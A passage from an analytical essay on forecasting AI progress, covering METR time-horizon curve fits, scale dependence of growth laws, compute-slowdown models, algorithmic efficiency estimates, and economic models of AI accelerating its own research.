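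The four shapes fit about equally well. Their scores for predicting held-out results differ by at most about 6 points, and their predicted success rates match the actual rates almost equally closely. With the straight line, the horizon doubles every 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1), similar to METR's figure since 2023.

The forecasts differ far more than the fits. The table shows Moss's mean dates, with 95% intervals, for a model to reach 50% time horizons of one month and 125 years. Moss links the 125-year threshold to the AI Futures Project's forecast for an automated coder.

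| Shape | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |

The curve that levels off almost never reaches either threshold. (Whether such a fit can find a real ceiling is a separate problem.)

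A 125-year horizon is about ten and a half doublings beyond a one-month horizon. The straight line takes 46 months to cover those doublings, at the same 4.3 months each, while the quadratic takes 25 months, an average of 2.4 months each. The choice between the two moves the projected date for a one-month horizon by ten months and the date for a 125-year horizon by more than two and a half years.

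Moss also tried a curve with a singularity. The data hardly changed the singularity's estimated date from the initial assumption, so they contain almost no information about whether or when one would come. The quadratic curve has no singularity, although its doubling times keep shrinking.

This need not conflict with Epoch AI's strong evidence of acceleration, because the two analyses mostly cover different periods. Moss's main data begin at about the time of the bend. When he added earlier models, the bend became visible and a single smooth curve did not follow it well, though the four shapes still fitted about equally well. Together, the analyses support faster growth after the bend than before it, but they do not establish whether growth has kept accelerating since.

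Of the curves Moss fits, only the power law could have shown growth slower than exponential without a ceiling, and its fit favoured growth faster than exponential. This is some evidence for continued acceleration, but the fit uses data from before METR's correction and includes models near the top of the task range. Moss also warns that all the intervals are too narrow, because the analysis treats the human times as exact.

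The level of the curve is also disputed. Moss calculates that the tasks a model can complete 80% of the time are about ten times shorter than the usual estimates suggest, because the harder tasks of a given length pull down the average. A statistician who works with METR agreed with the definition but got horizons twice as long as METR's using a different statistical model. The answer matters for what AI can do now, but it would move the whole curve up or down without changing its shape, and in most of Moss's forecasts it moves the dates by about a year.

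### The growth law depends on the unit

So far, "faster than exponential" has referred to the time horizon. The same progress gives a different growth law on another scale. If one doubling of the horizon H goes with m points of ECI, written E, then

log₂ H = E/m + constant

If E curves upward, H therefore grows faster than exponentially. The conversion of 5 points of E per doubling of H is approximate. It fits METR's doubling time of 131 days, but METR's faster estimate of 89 days gives 3.4 points, and the rise from GPT-4 to GPT-5 gives about 4.

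The table starts from GPT-5, which has an ECI score of 150 and a time horizon of 3.6 hours, and shows a steady gain of 14 ECI points a year on three scales. The third scale is an invented measure that becomes infinite when ECI reaches 200.

| Scale | Start | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | 150 | 164 | 178 | 192 | Linear |
| Time horizon, 5 points per doubling | 3.6 hours | 25 hours | 170 hours | 1,200 hours | Exponential |
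| 100/(200 − ECI) | 2 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 12.5 | Hyperbolic, infinite after 3.6 years |

Nothing about the underlying models differs between the rows, so a forecaster who changes the scale has to change the growth law with it.

Human time is an appealing scale because everybody understands it. But the horizon can serve as a measure of capability only if longer tasks are harder for AI, and equal multiples of length mean equal increases in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. In their simpler model, the chance p that an AI completes a task of length t follows

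ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β·f(log₂ t)

Here α is the AI's ability and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get harder. The function f converts human time into difficulty for AI. METR in effect assumes f is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian let f be any function that never decreases, and estimated it from the results.

They found that f is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A task that takes a programmer half an hour is, on average, hardly more difficult for AI than one that takes a few minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. On tasks left out of the fit, their models scored better than the straight-line version on all twelve measures, with most of the improvement coming from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

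The formula also shows what a bend in f does to a trend. At the 50% horizon, α = β·f(log₂ H). If ability rises at a steady rate c per year, then

doubling time = β·f′/c

where f′ is the slope of f at that horizon. When the slope halves, the horizon doubles in half the time, with no change in the pace of AI progress. The horizon crosses a flat stretch very quickly and slows down again afterwards. Someone who saw only the horizons could mistake this for a burst of acceleration and then a slowdown.

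METR's published trend largely avoids this problem. Nguyen and Fithian plotted the abilities without converting them to human time, and the rescaled abilities matched METR's log-scale horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). METR's straight-line fit uses a model's results on every task, so the flat stretch has little influence on it. In effect, METR's chart is closer to a chart of ability than of human time, and its steady rise, which Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute, is a finding about ability measured in this way.

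Nobody knows the shape of f for tasks longer than about a day, because there are hardly any such tasks to measure it with. If ability keeps rising at a steady pace, horizons will grow rapidly if month-long tasks are only slightly harder for AI than week-long ones, but their growth will slow if month-long tasks are much harder. *AI 2027* assumes that each doubling is easier than the last, which amounts to assuming that f flattens out for long tasks. That may be true, but METR's present results can't confirm it, however well a curve fits them.

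### Horizons measured against people

METR's horizon uses the same success rate at every task length, although people also fail more often on longer tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* instead proposes measuring the longest task on which an AI is at least as reliable as the people METR paid to do the tasks.

On this measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the usual 50% horizon over the same period. A hyperbola also fitted much better than an exponential, with 99% of the weight on the Akaike criterion, which like BIC penalises extra parameters. For the usual horizon, the two curves fitted almost equally well, with 55% of the weight on the exponential.

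The reason is in the formula. Suppose the log-odds of success fall in a straight line with the logarithm of task length, as a − b·log₂ t for an AI and a_h − b_h·log₂ t for people. The lines cross where

log₂ t = (a − a_h)/(b − b_h)

AI models are more reliable than these people on short tasks, but their reliability falls faster as tasks get longer, so b is larger than b_h. As b approaches b_h, the denominator approaches zero and the crossing point goes to infinity. If the gap between the two slopes shrinks at a steady pace, the crossing point becomes infinite on a definite date, even if nothing else about the AI grows without limit.

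The measure came close to becoming infinite in late 2025. The difference in slopes fell from 0.20 for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to 0.02 for Claude Opus 4.5, and the horizon rose from 440 minutes to 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. According to the essay, this number isn't meant literally, since the fitted success rates of both people and AI are practically zero on tasks of that length.

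The jump disappears if people's success rate on long tasks was underestimated. METR's fit puts that rate at 22% for 16-hour tasks, but METR thinks the people had too little incentive to finish long tasks. If they could complete 50%, Opus 4.5's horizon falls to 36 minutes, slightly below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 39. Because the fitted curve is a hyperbola, the projected date for AI to exceed people at every task length changes much less than the measurements behind it. It moves from September to December 2026, or to April 2027 if people could complete 80%.

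The argument for hyperbolic growth is sound for this measure, because an AI more reliable than people at every task length would have an infinite horizon. That wouldn't mean it could do tasks of any length, because only the measure becomes infinite, as in Ord's example of the average time between failures. The fitted curve for people gives them about a 3% chance of completing a month-long task of this kind, so an AI could do better than people and still almost always fail.

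### What does not depend on the scale

Rescaling ECI does not change how models rank or when they were released. OpenAI's o1 outscored the best non-reasoning model of December 2024, and it would still do so on a rescaled index. The evidence for a jump with reasoning models is therefore stronger than the evidence for a change in slope, which depends on the scale.

The slopes are harder to compare because they cover different parts of the scale. Non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year between 126 and 138, and reasoning models gained 14 a year between 137 and 162. If a point above 137 represents less improvement than one below it, some of the acceleration disappears. METR's finding that Anthropic made two years of progress in one has the same weakness. The evidence for acceleration would be stronger if two groups of models had covered the same range at different speeds.

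ECI points do have a concrete meaning, though. Under the index's formula, equal gains in points always multiply the ratio of marks won to marks lost on a given benchmark by the same factor. On WeirdML, a gain of 14 points roughly triples that ratio. The straight line since September 2024 therefore means that the ratio on a fixed test of that kind has tripled about once a year. That is one reasonable definition of steady progress.

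The agreement between ECI and the time horizon adds some support for a real acceleration in 2024, but less than two independent measurements would. Lewis's essay *General capability* (2026), which calls the question of exponential capability growth malformed, points out that people design benchmarks with current AI models in mind, so the tests themselves may have caused the bend in both measures. This objection is hard to dismiss while most of the tests consist of mathematics and programming, and the lack of acceleration on WeirdML supports it slightly.

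A forecast is least ambiguous when it names a capability level and estimates when AI will reach it. A straight line in ECI and an exponential in the time horizon give the same date, as long as the relationship between the two measures holds. Three of Moss's curves reach a one-month horizon, and their dates are less than a year apart, so an exponential is a workable assumption for that horizon, though an earlier date is a serious possibility. The date for a 125-year horizon depends mainly on the assumed curve and on a conversion between human time and difficulty that nobody has measured.

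Forecasters also have to specify which tasks count. METR found similar exponential trends in several other fields, but the horizons differed greatly between fields. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts with OpenAI's data on its own research work. From June to October 2026, the length of task that AI completed there with 80% success grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. The data cover only four months, but they measure the kind of work that many of the forecasts are about.

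## How far capability growth depends on compute growth

Long lead times and limits on capital and electricity may slow compute growth later this decade. If they do, capability growth will probably slow too. In the model that Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker present in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, halving the relative growth rate of compute also halves the relative growth rate of METR's time horizon.

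### From compute to time horizon

The model starts from effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by a factor A for better algorithms. If a new method gets the same result with a third of the arithmetic, A triples. The time horizon H depends only on the product:

H = F(A·C)

Let γ be the percentage by which H rises when effective compute rises 1%, and let g stand for relative growth rates. Then

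g_H = γ·(g_C + g_A)

The next equation describes how algorithms improve. Researchers find better ones by running experiments, and the model treats experiment compute E as the only input:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β)·E^λ

Here λ sets how much extra progress comes from extra experiments, and β sets how much harder new ideas are to find as A rises. Dividing by A shows that the relative growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ/A^β. This rate is steady only when E^λ and A^β grow equally fast, which gives g_A = (λ/β)·g_E. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress gets halfway to this steady rate within months because compute is growing so quickly.

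Finally, they assume that developers split their research and development (R&D) compute between training and experiments in fixed proportions. C and E then both grow at the same rate g as the total:

g_H = γ·(1 + λ/β)·g

Between 2019 and 2025, R&D compute and the time horizon both grew at roughly constant rates. If these rates, g and g_H, are constant, then γ is too, so F is a power law. If the power law continues to hold, the horizon's growth rate will remain proportional to compute's.

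The two constant trends would look the same if algorithms improved at a fixed pace regardless of compute. Suppose training compute grows 4x and algorithms improve 3.5x a year, and γ is 0.45. The table shows what happens if compute growth then slows to 2x a year.

| Case | Algorithms | Effective compute | Horizon doubles every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute grows 4x a year | 3.5x | 14x | 7 months |
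| Compute grows 2x, algorithms slow in proportion | 1.9x | 3.7x | 14 months |
| Compute grows 2x, algorithms keep their pace | 3.5x | 7x | 9.5 months |

### A test on two model families

Whitfill and colleagues checked the power law on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family has models of several sizes that share nearly the same algorithms, so they differ mainly in training compute. Under the power law, horizon plotted against compute on log axes should be a straight line, with the same slope for both families.

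They estimated most of the horizons from benchmark scores. They also ran METR's own tasks on the Llama models, though less carefully than METR usually does. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups they compared, and 95% after they corrected for Meta's use of the same training data for every size of Llama. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times the training compute gives a horizon about 2.8 times as long.

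This is reasonable support for the power law over about four orders of magnitude, but it comes from only two families. The comparison holds algorithms fixed, so it doesn't test the equation for A. It is still an assumption that algorithmic progress slows along with compute growth.

That assumption rules out acceleration from software alone. If experiment compute is the only constraint on research, more or better AI researchers can't speed it up. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this, and claim accuracy only until such acceleration begins, if it does.

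Adding human researchers to the equation changes little. In a calculation using estimates for OpenAI, whose staff had grown 1.6x a year, halving compute growth lowers the horizon's growth rate by about 45% instead of 50%. But AI agents that do research could make the labour supply grow much faster. If compute grows 4x a year and labour 10x, the same formula gives a fall of only 28%.

That case is less far-fetched than it was in 2025. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months (cited in Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026).

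### The projected delay

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025, and converted the dollars into FLOP. On this path, compute growth stays near its old pace until about 2028 and then slows. They forecast a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033, instead of 2029 as the simple trend suggests. At 80% success, the delay is seven years.

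The delay is longer at 80% because that milestone is further away when the slowdown starts. If the horizon's growth rate fell to a third, a milestone one year away would be delayed by two years, and one three years away would be delayed by six.

The delays therefore depend heavily on how far AI gets before compute growth slows. The forecast assumes that horizons double every seven months, but they have recently doubled faster. If that pace continues, AI would reach more milestones before 2028. However, a curve with a falling slope fits the Llama and Qwen data slightly better than a power law. That curve delays a one-week horizon at 50% success by seven years instead of two. Using either curve also means assuming that it holds for month-long tasks, whose difficulty for AI nobody has measured.

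### Algorithms that work better at scale

Forecasters often skip the equation for A and multiply compute growth by a fixed rate of algorithmic progress. They usually take that rate from a single paper. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the compute needed for a given performance fell by a factor of about 3 each year between 2012 and 2023, or 22,000-fold in total. Whitfill and colleagues estimate 3.5x a year from time horizons, with a 95% interval of about 1.9x to 37x.

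Some estimates are far higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the models that reached each capability level with the least training compute, and finds that algorithmic efficiency grew 16x to 60x a year in 2023–2025. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain AI, cites estimates from 3x to 60x. With training compute growing 5x a year, that range implies effective compute would grow 15x to 300x a year.

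A fixed rate assumes that a better algorithm saves the same fraction of compute in small training runs as in large ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this on small language models by removing innovations one at a time and measuring how much more compute the models then needed. Together, the innovations saved 7.9x compared with an LSTM, the older network design that the Transformer replaced. Multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7x. Even with published estimates for innovations they hadn't tested, the total at small scale was under 100x, far short of 22,000x.

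Much of the missing progress appeared when they varied the scale. The Transformer's compute saving over the LSTM was 7.9x at a modest level of performance and 29x at a more demanding one. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023, they estimated a saving of 352x for an early type of Transformer. At that scale, a better way of dividing compute between model size and training data multiplies the saving by a further 3.7. Together, these two changes account for 88% of the total 3,360x saving on a log scale.

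The saving grows because the two designs follow different power laws. Suppose the avoidable part of an LSTM's error falls as C^(−a) and that of a Transformer as C^(−b), with b larger than a. A Transformer then matches an LSTM trained with compute C while using only C/f, where

f ∝ C^(1 − a/b)

The saving f rises with compute even if nobody invents anything new. Gundlach and colleagues find that if developers train ever larger Transformers of the same design, their algorithms appear to improve 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but not at all relative to an ordinary Transformer.

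This causes two problems for a fixed rate. First, savings of this kind stop growing if compute stops growing, so a forecaster who combines slow compute growth with 3x a year from algorithms may be counting gains that depended on fast compute growth. Second, a rate measured from 2012 partly double-counts how well Transformers use extra compute, because the slope of 0.45 comes from Transformers and already reflects that advantage. The 3.5x estimate avoids double counting because it is the horizon growth that remains after the slope has accounted for compute.

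Scale dependence also makes effective compute grow at a rate proportional to compute's growth rate, but for a different reason. If the saving rises as C^d, effective compute rises as C^(1+d), so it always grows 1 + d times as fast as compute. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that including this kind of progress in its framework is equivalent to multiplying investment growth by some factor. Gundlach and colleagues assume that compute grows 4.1x a year, so the 63% figure implies that d is about 0.35.

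Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability is min(A, C)·C, where A is the quality of algorithms and C is the amount of compute. While A is smaller than C, capability rises in proportion to A. Once A exceeds C, better algorithms add nothing until compute catches up, so even a brilliant automated researcher with a fixed amount of hardware would soon be unable to raise capability further.

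They also give the best reason to doubt that history shows a fixed limit. Researchers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because they expected compute to keep growing. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Algorithmic progress could then slow less than the past relationship suggests.

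The evidence for scale dependence is disputed. Ho and colleagues let the exponents in their scaling laws change over time and found a negligible effect, though their test was designed to detect steady drift and may have missed a single jump when the Transformer arrived. But Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate from models with fewer than 30 million parameters, and better-tuned LSTMs might have narrowed the gap with Transformers. Their study also stops in 2023, before reasoning models.

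### GPT-5 and the test of 2025

OpenAI's GPT-5 (released August 2025) probably used less training compute than its GPT-4.5 (released February 2025), according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). GPT-5 still did better on many useful tasks, including coding.

Time horizons grew unusually fast in the same year, rising more than fivefold in the nine months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. With a slope of 0.45, that rise requires about 40 times as much effective compute. If training compute had stayed flat, algorithms would have had to become about 40 times as efficient in nine months, compared with an estimated average gain of 3.5-fold a year.

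Capability may depend less on training compute than forecasters assumed. Before September 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, the later stage that includes reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimates that new reasoning methods then let developers cut pre-training compute about tenfold without losing performance. In its example, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training achieve what previously took $200 million of pre-training.

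The largest training runs did not produce clearly better models. Most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, although the compute used in the largest runs was growing 5x a year. xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, according to Transformer. If researchers keep finding training methods that need less compute, a compute slowdown would delay capability growth by much less than seven years.

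However, pre-training still worked. tmychow's blog post *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* used Meta's Llama 3 models to estimate how performance rises with pre-training compute. GPT-4.5, with ten times the pre-training compute of GPT-4, did at least as well as that trend predicted. OpenAI had found a cheaper way to improve its models, and market pressure left it little time to apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5.

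The other reading is that different uses of compute replaced a larger final run. This fits the model better, because the model's input is total R&D compute. Final training runs accounted for only 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, according to Denain and Wu, and much of the rest went to experiments. Epoch AI estimates that total R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. OpenAI therefore probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5's final run was smaller.

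That explains why progress continued, but not why it sped up. Even if each dollar bought 50% more computing power than a year earlier, $9 billion would buy only 2.7 times as much as $5 billion had. OpenAI's R&D compute had grown roughly 3.3x a year since 2018, about as fast as the time horizon. On these figures, the model predicts that the time horizon would double every seven months or more slowly in 2025, whereas the time horizons of the two Claude models imply a doubling every 113 days.

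Reinforcement learning could account for the difference, because it started from a small base. Epoch AI cites one estimate that compute for this kind of post-training grows tenfold every four months. At that pace, it would rise from 1% to 100% of pre-training compute in eight months. Epoch AI did not expect such growth to last much more than a year. Reasoning models also use more compute for each answer, and this extra compute doesn't count as training or R&D compute.

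On this account, A had a large one-time rise in 2025, after which horizon growth should fall back towards the pace of compute growth. The model's long-run averages can still be accurate, but only if discoveries like reasoning occur about as often as they did in 2019–2025. Over two or three years, one such discovery can matter more than a large change in compute growth.

Cunningham and colleagues note that training compute estimates for models since 2024 are scarce and uncertain, so outsiders can't yet use them to tell which reading is right. Time horizons could provide a better test once reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as total compute. If horizons then keep doubling every four months without faster growth in R&D compute, either the proportional model is wrong or software has begun to accelerate its own progress. A return to seven-month doublings would favour the model and make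 the long delays it predicts after 2028 more believable.

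## How AI progress could speed up its own growth

A growth rate can rise with size when a quantity helps to produce more of itself. AI could grow this way, because AI systems already do some of the research that leads to better ones. The human population grew faster and faster in this way for centuries, until a larger population no longer led to faster growth.

### The population hyperbola

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a hyperbola to the world's population:

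N(t) = c / (tₛ − t)

The relative growth rate of this curve is N/c, so doubling the population doubles its relative growth rate (r = 2). Von Foerster and his coauthors called their paper "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", after the date when the curve reaches infinity. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) explains that the exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday.

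The forecast stayed close to the actual population for forty years. With the original constant, c = 1.8 × 10¹¹ person-years, the curve gives 6.7 billion people for 2000, about 10% more than the actual 6.1 billion. For mid-2023 it gives over 50 billion, but the actual population was about 8 billion.

The population's growth rate diverged from the hyperbolic curve long before its size did. The growth rate peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s and had fallen to about 1.3% by 2000, when the rate on the curve was nearly 4%. The population was still close to the curve in 2000, partly because it had at first grown faster than the curve after the Second World War.

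Yakovenko refitted the hyperbola with data up to 2023, which moves the singularity to 2030. He dates the slowdown to the years after 2000, but his hyperbola already overshoots in 2000, giving about 8.5 billion people, so the 1960s seem a better date. He also finds that no single hyperbola fits all of history. Around 1700, growth at a given population size became about four times as fast, which he attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. In the growth equation dX/dt = kX^r, k rose fourfold while r stayed near 2.

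Michael Kremer's 1993 model explains why growth might have followed such a curve. It assumes that everyone has the same small chance of having a useful idea and can use other people's ideas, so the relative growth rate of technology is proportional to population. In a poor farming society, better technology produces more food, and the population grows until it has used up the gain. Population therefore grows in step with technology, and its relative growth rate is also proportional to its size.

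The loop broke because families had fewer children as they became richer, so better technology no longer produced more inventors. People kept having new ideas, but growth in the number of inventors stopped accelerating.

### From human researchers to AI researchers

AI could restore the missing step, because a company can run more AI researchers as soon as it has more computing power or more efficient software. The usual starting point for modelling this is an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In Ord's notation it is

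dA/dt = δL^λ·A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is ½, four times as many researchers make only twice as much progress. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker used the same equation with experiment compute in place of L, and β again measures how much harder ideas become to find. If β is 1, doubling A halves the relative growth rate that the same researchers achieve.

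With a fixed number of researchers, the growth exponent is 1 − β, which is below 1 whenever ideas get harder to find. Growth is then slower than exponential, and technology can keep growing at a steady rate only if the number of researchers keeps rising.

Now suppose AI does all the research, and let A be the efficiency of AI software. Halving the computing power that one AI researcher needs doubles the number that a company can run on the same chips. With C for the computing power devoted to research, L = C·A. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

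dA/dt = δC^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

The growth exponent r is now 1 + λ − β, which exceeds 1 exactly when λ > β (equivalently, λ/β > 1). In that case, efficiency grows hyperbolically even if the number of chips stays constant.

The ratio λ/β is easy to confuse with the growth exponent because several authors call it "r". Both have a threshold of 1, but their values differ everywhere else. The table converts one into the other for two values of λ and shows how long each doubling takes compared with the one before.

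| λ/β | Growth exponent if λ = 1 | Next doubling takes | Growth exponent if λ = ½ | Next doubling takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.57 | 135% as long | 0.79 | 116% as long |
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 1 | 100% |
| 1.4 | 1.29 | 82% | 1.14 | 91% |
| 3 | 1.67 | 63% | 1.33 | 79% |

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, work through two cases in which λ is 1 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. If λ/β is 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and if that pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than three months. If λ/β is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and progress gradually fizzles out.

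Even the fizzle yields a roughly 30-fold improvement in the first ten months. Eth and Davidson expect companies to be able to run orders of magnitude more AI researchers than there are leading human ones, so automation would also bring a large one-time increase in research effort. λ/β therefore determines whether progress keeps accelerating after that increase, but not how fast it is at first.

Ord points out that this is a model of efficiency rather than intelligence, since the number of researchers grows but they never get smarter. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent, presumably whenever that was the better option.

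### Estimates of λ/β for software

If research effort and technology both grow at steady rates, λ/β equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. Most published estimates for software come from *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), which uses more elaborate statistical versions of this comparison. Eth and Davidson collected that paper's central estimates and added a rough one for algorithms in general.

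| Field | What improved | Central estimate of λ/β |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | Compute needed for training | 1.4 |
| Computer chess | Compute needed for a given playing strength | 0.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | Data needed for training | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems (SAT) | Efficiency | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | Efficiency | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | Efficiency on large problems | about 4 |

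The computer-vision estimate is the most relevant because it concerns the training of neural networks. The solvers for logic problems and linear programming mostly don't use neural networks, and the reinforcement-learning estimate is about data rather than compute. The 90% interval for computer vision runs from 0.8 to 2.4, which is consistent with both slowing progress and rapid acceleration.

Uncertainty about what counts as research effort makes the true range wider than the intervals. The estimate for computer vision measured effort by counting people who had published papers on both vision and deep learning. Erdil and colleagues explain that such a narrow count can grow much faster than a broad one when a field is new, because it starts from almost nothing. Faster growth in measured effort lowers the estimate of λ/β. For algorithms in general, the estimate of 4 comes from dividing efficiency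 growth of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in American programmers and computer-science degrees. If the number of people improving algorithms had really grown 14% a year, the estimate would be 2.

A more basic problem is that the data often can't show that research effort matters at all. Erdil and colleagues say that in practice there may be no measure of effort that fits the data significantly better than a model in which λ is zero. The record for the chess program Stockfish also contains a large jump in 2020, when its developers added neural networks. A smooth law fits such a jump poorly, and someone who had fitted the law in 2019 could not have anticipated it.

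Later papers have added less evidence than their number suggests. Davidson and Houlden say in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) that their paper and Eth and Davidson's both draw heavily on the same 2024 estimates.

For language models, Cunningham and colleagues estimate λ/β by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If both grow 3x a year, λ/β is ln 3 / ln 3 = 1, which is on the threshold. Their survey of the literature includes much lower and higher rates of algorithmic progress. If research effort still grows 3x a year, the estimate of 2.5x a year for the largest models would make λ/β about 0.8, and an estimate of 10x a year would make it about 2.1.

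Eth and Davidson raise their estimate to between 1 and 4, because efficiency figures leave out new capabilities and improvements made after training. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with a fixed stock of chips.

### Whether experiments get cheaper

The reduction for fixed hardware depends on how much research relies on experiments. Suppose research effort is L^a·E^(1−a), where E is the number of experiments and a is the weight of researchers. If the stock of chips allows only a fixed number of experiments, the growth exponent becomes 1 + aλ − β, and growth accelerates only if a·λ/β exceeds 1. With the computer-vision estimate of 1.4 for λ/β, a would have to be more than 0.71.

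But better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If the same chips can run twice as many experiments whenever A doubles, E grows in proportion to A. The exponent then returns to 1 + λ − β, and the fixed stock of chips no longer affects whether growth accelerates.

The main question is whether useful experiments stay the same size as AI improves. Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute, which suggests that researchers can learn a lot from small experiments. They also concede that researchers may need larger experiments as models become more capable, and that past progress may have come from picking the easiest discoveries at each new scale of hardware. If so, λ/β measured while compute was growing is too high for a period when compute isn't growing.

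Economists have tried to estimate how well researchers can substitute for experiments, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive. A laboratory could find out more by randomly assigning extra researchers to some teams and extra compute to others, but this would be expensive. Varying the amount of AI labour instead would be cheaper.

### The time each round takes

Jones's equation treats progress as continuous, so any improvement immediately helps to produce the next one. In reality someone has to train a new model, or at least build and test a new tool, before it can contribute to research. Ord calls the time each cycle of improvement takes the generation time. He shows that a singularity requires generation times to shrink quickly towards zero.

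Suppose AI capability starts at 2 and each round of research adds the square of the current capability. Capability rises to 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million after four rounds, which take two years if each round lasts six months. In the continuous version, dA/dt = A², capability becomes infinite halfway through the first round.

If each generation takes a fixed time, there can be no singularity, because only a finite number of generations fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount, however large. Growth that would be hyperbolic in the continuous equation becomes double-exponential. The same is true if generation times shrink but never fall below some minimum.

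For a singularity, the generation times must add up to a finite total, as they do if each round takes half as long as the one before. As with doubling times, shrinking towards zero is not enough. Ord finds that if the total is finite, the size of the improvements hardly matters. Adding the same fixed amount in every round produces a singularity, and so do shrinking amounts if their sum grows without bound.

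Generation time differs from doubling time. In the example with six-month rounds, the doubling time shrinks towards zero while the generation time stays at six months.

Eth and Davidson had already considered this problem for training runs. They suggest that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. A 30-fold gain, for instance, could cut a run to a third of its length and leave a tenfold gain to improve the model. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs fit into 20 months. They conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

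The arithmetic is right, but the argument works only if training times keep shrinking indefinitely, which Ord thinks is highly unlikely. Some feedback loops take only seconds, such as an AI rewriting the software around a model, but those gains would probably run out soon if the model itself stayed the same. Improving pre-training takes months, and developing a successor to the most advanced chip-making machines could take decades.

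Growth may still be extremely fast even if there is a minimum generation time. Suppose capability doubles with every generation, the first generation takes six months, and each later one takes 75% as long as the one before. Without a minimum, capability becomes infinite after 24 months. If no generation can take less than a month, capability follows the same path for about 21 months, by which time it has risen 128-fold. It then doubles every month, reaching about 1,000 times its starting level at month 24.

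Ord therefore expects growth to pass through four phases. It starts as an exponential at the pace of human research, accelerates as AI shortens the rounds, settles into a faster exponential once the rounds can't get any shorter, and finally levels off. A hyperbola could fit the second phase well, but extrapolating it would give wrong predictions for the later phases. Nobody knows how fast the later exponential would be or when growth would start to level off. Genewein and colleagues similarly say that it is unknown when frictions in general would take effect, because AI has only just begun to automate its own research.

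### How strong the loop was in 2026

The most direct attempt to measure the loop is a calculation by Cunningham and colleagues from September 2026. They ask whether progress would accelerate with no growth in outside inputs such as staff and chips, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. It happens if the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

- the return to research, which is λ/β
- the relative increase in research effort for each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)
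- the number of ECI points gained each time effective compute rises by a factor of e (about 2.72)

They take the first number to be 1 and estimate the third at 6.5, which is equivalent to 4.5 points per doubling of effective compute. The second number must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 15% per point.

To see where the threshold comes from, suppose a discovery makes algorithms 1% more efficient, which raises ECI by 0.065 points. If each point adds 15% to research effort, effort rises by 1%. That eventually makes algorithms another 1% more efficient, and the process repeats, with each gain as large as the last.

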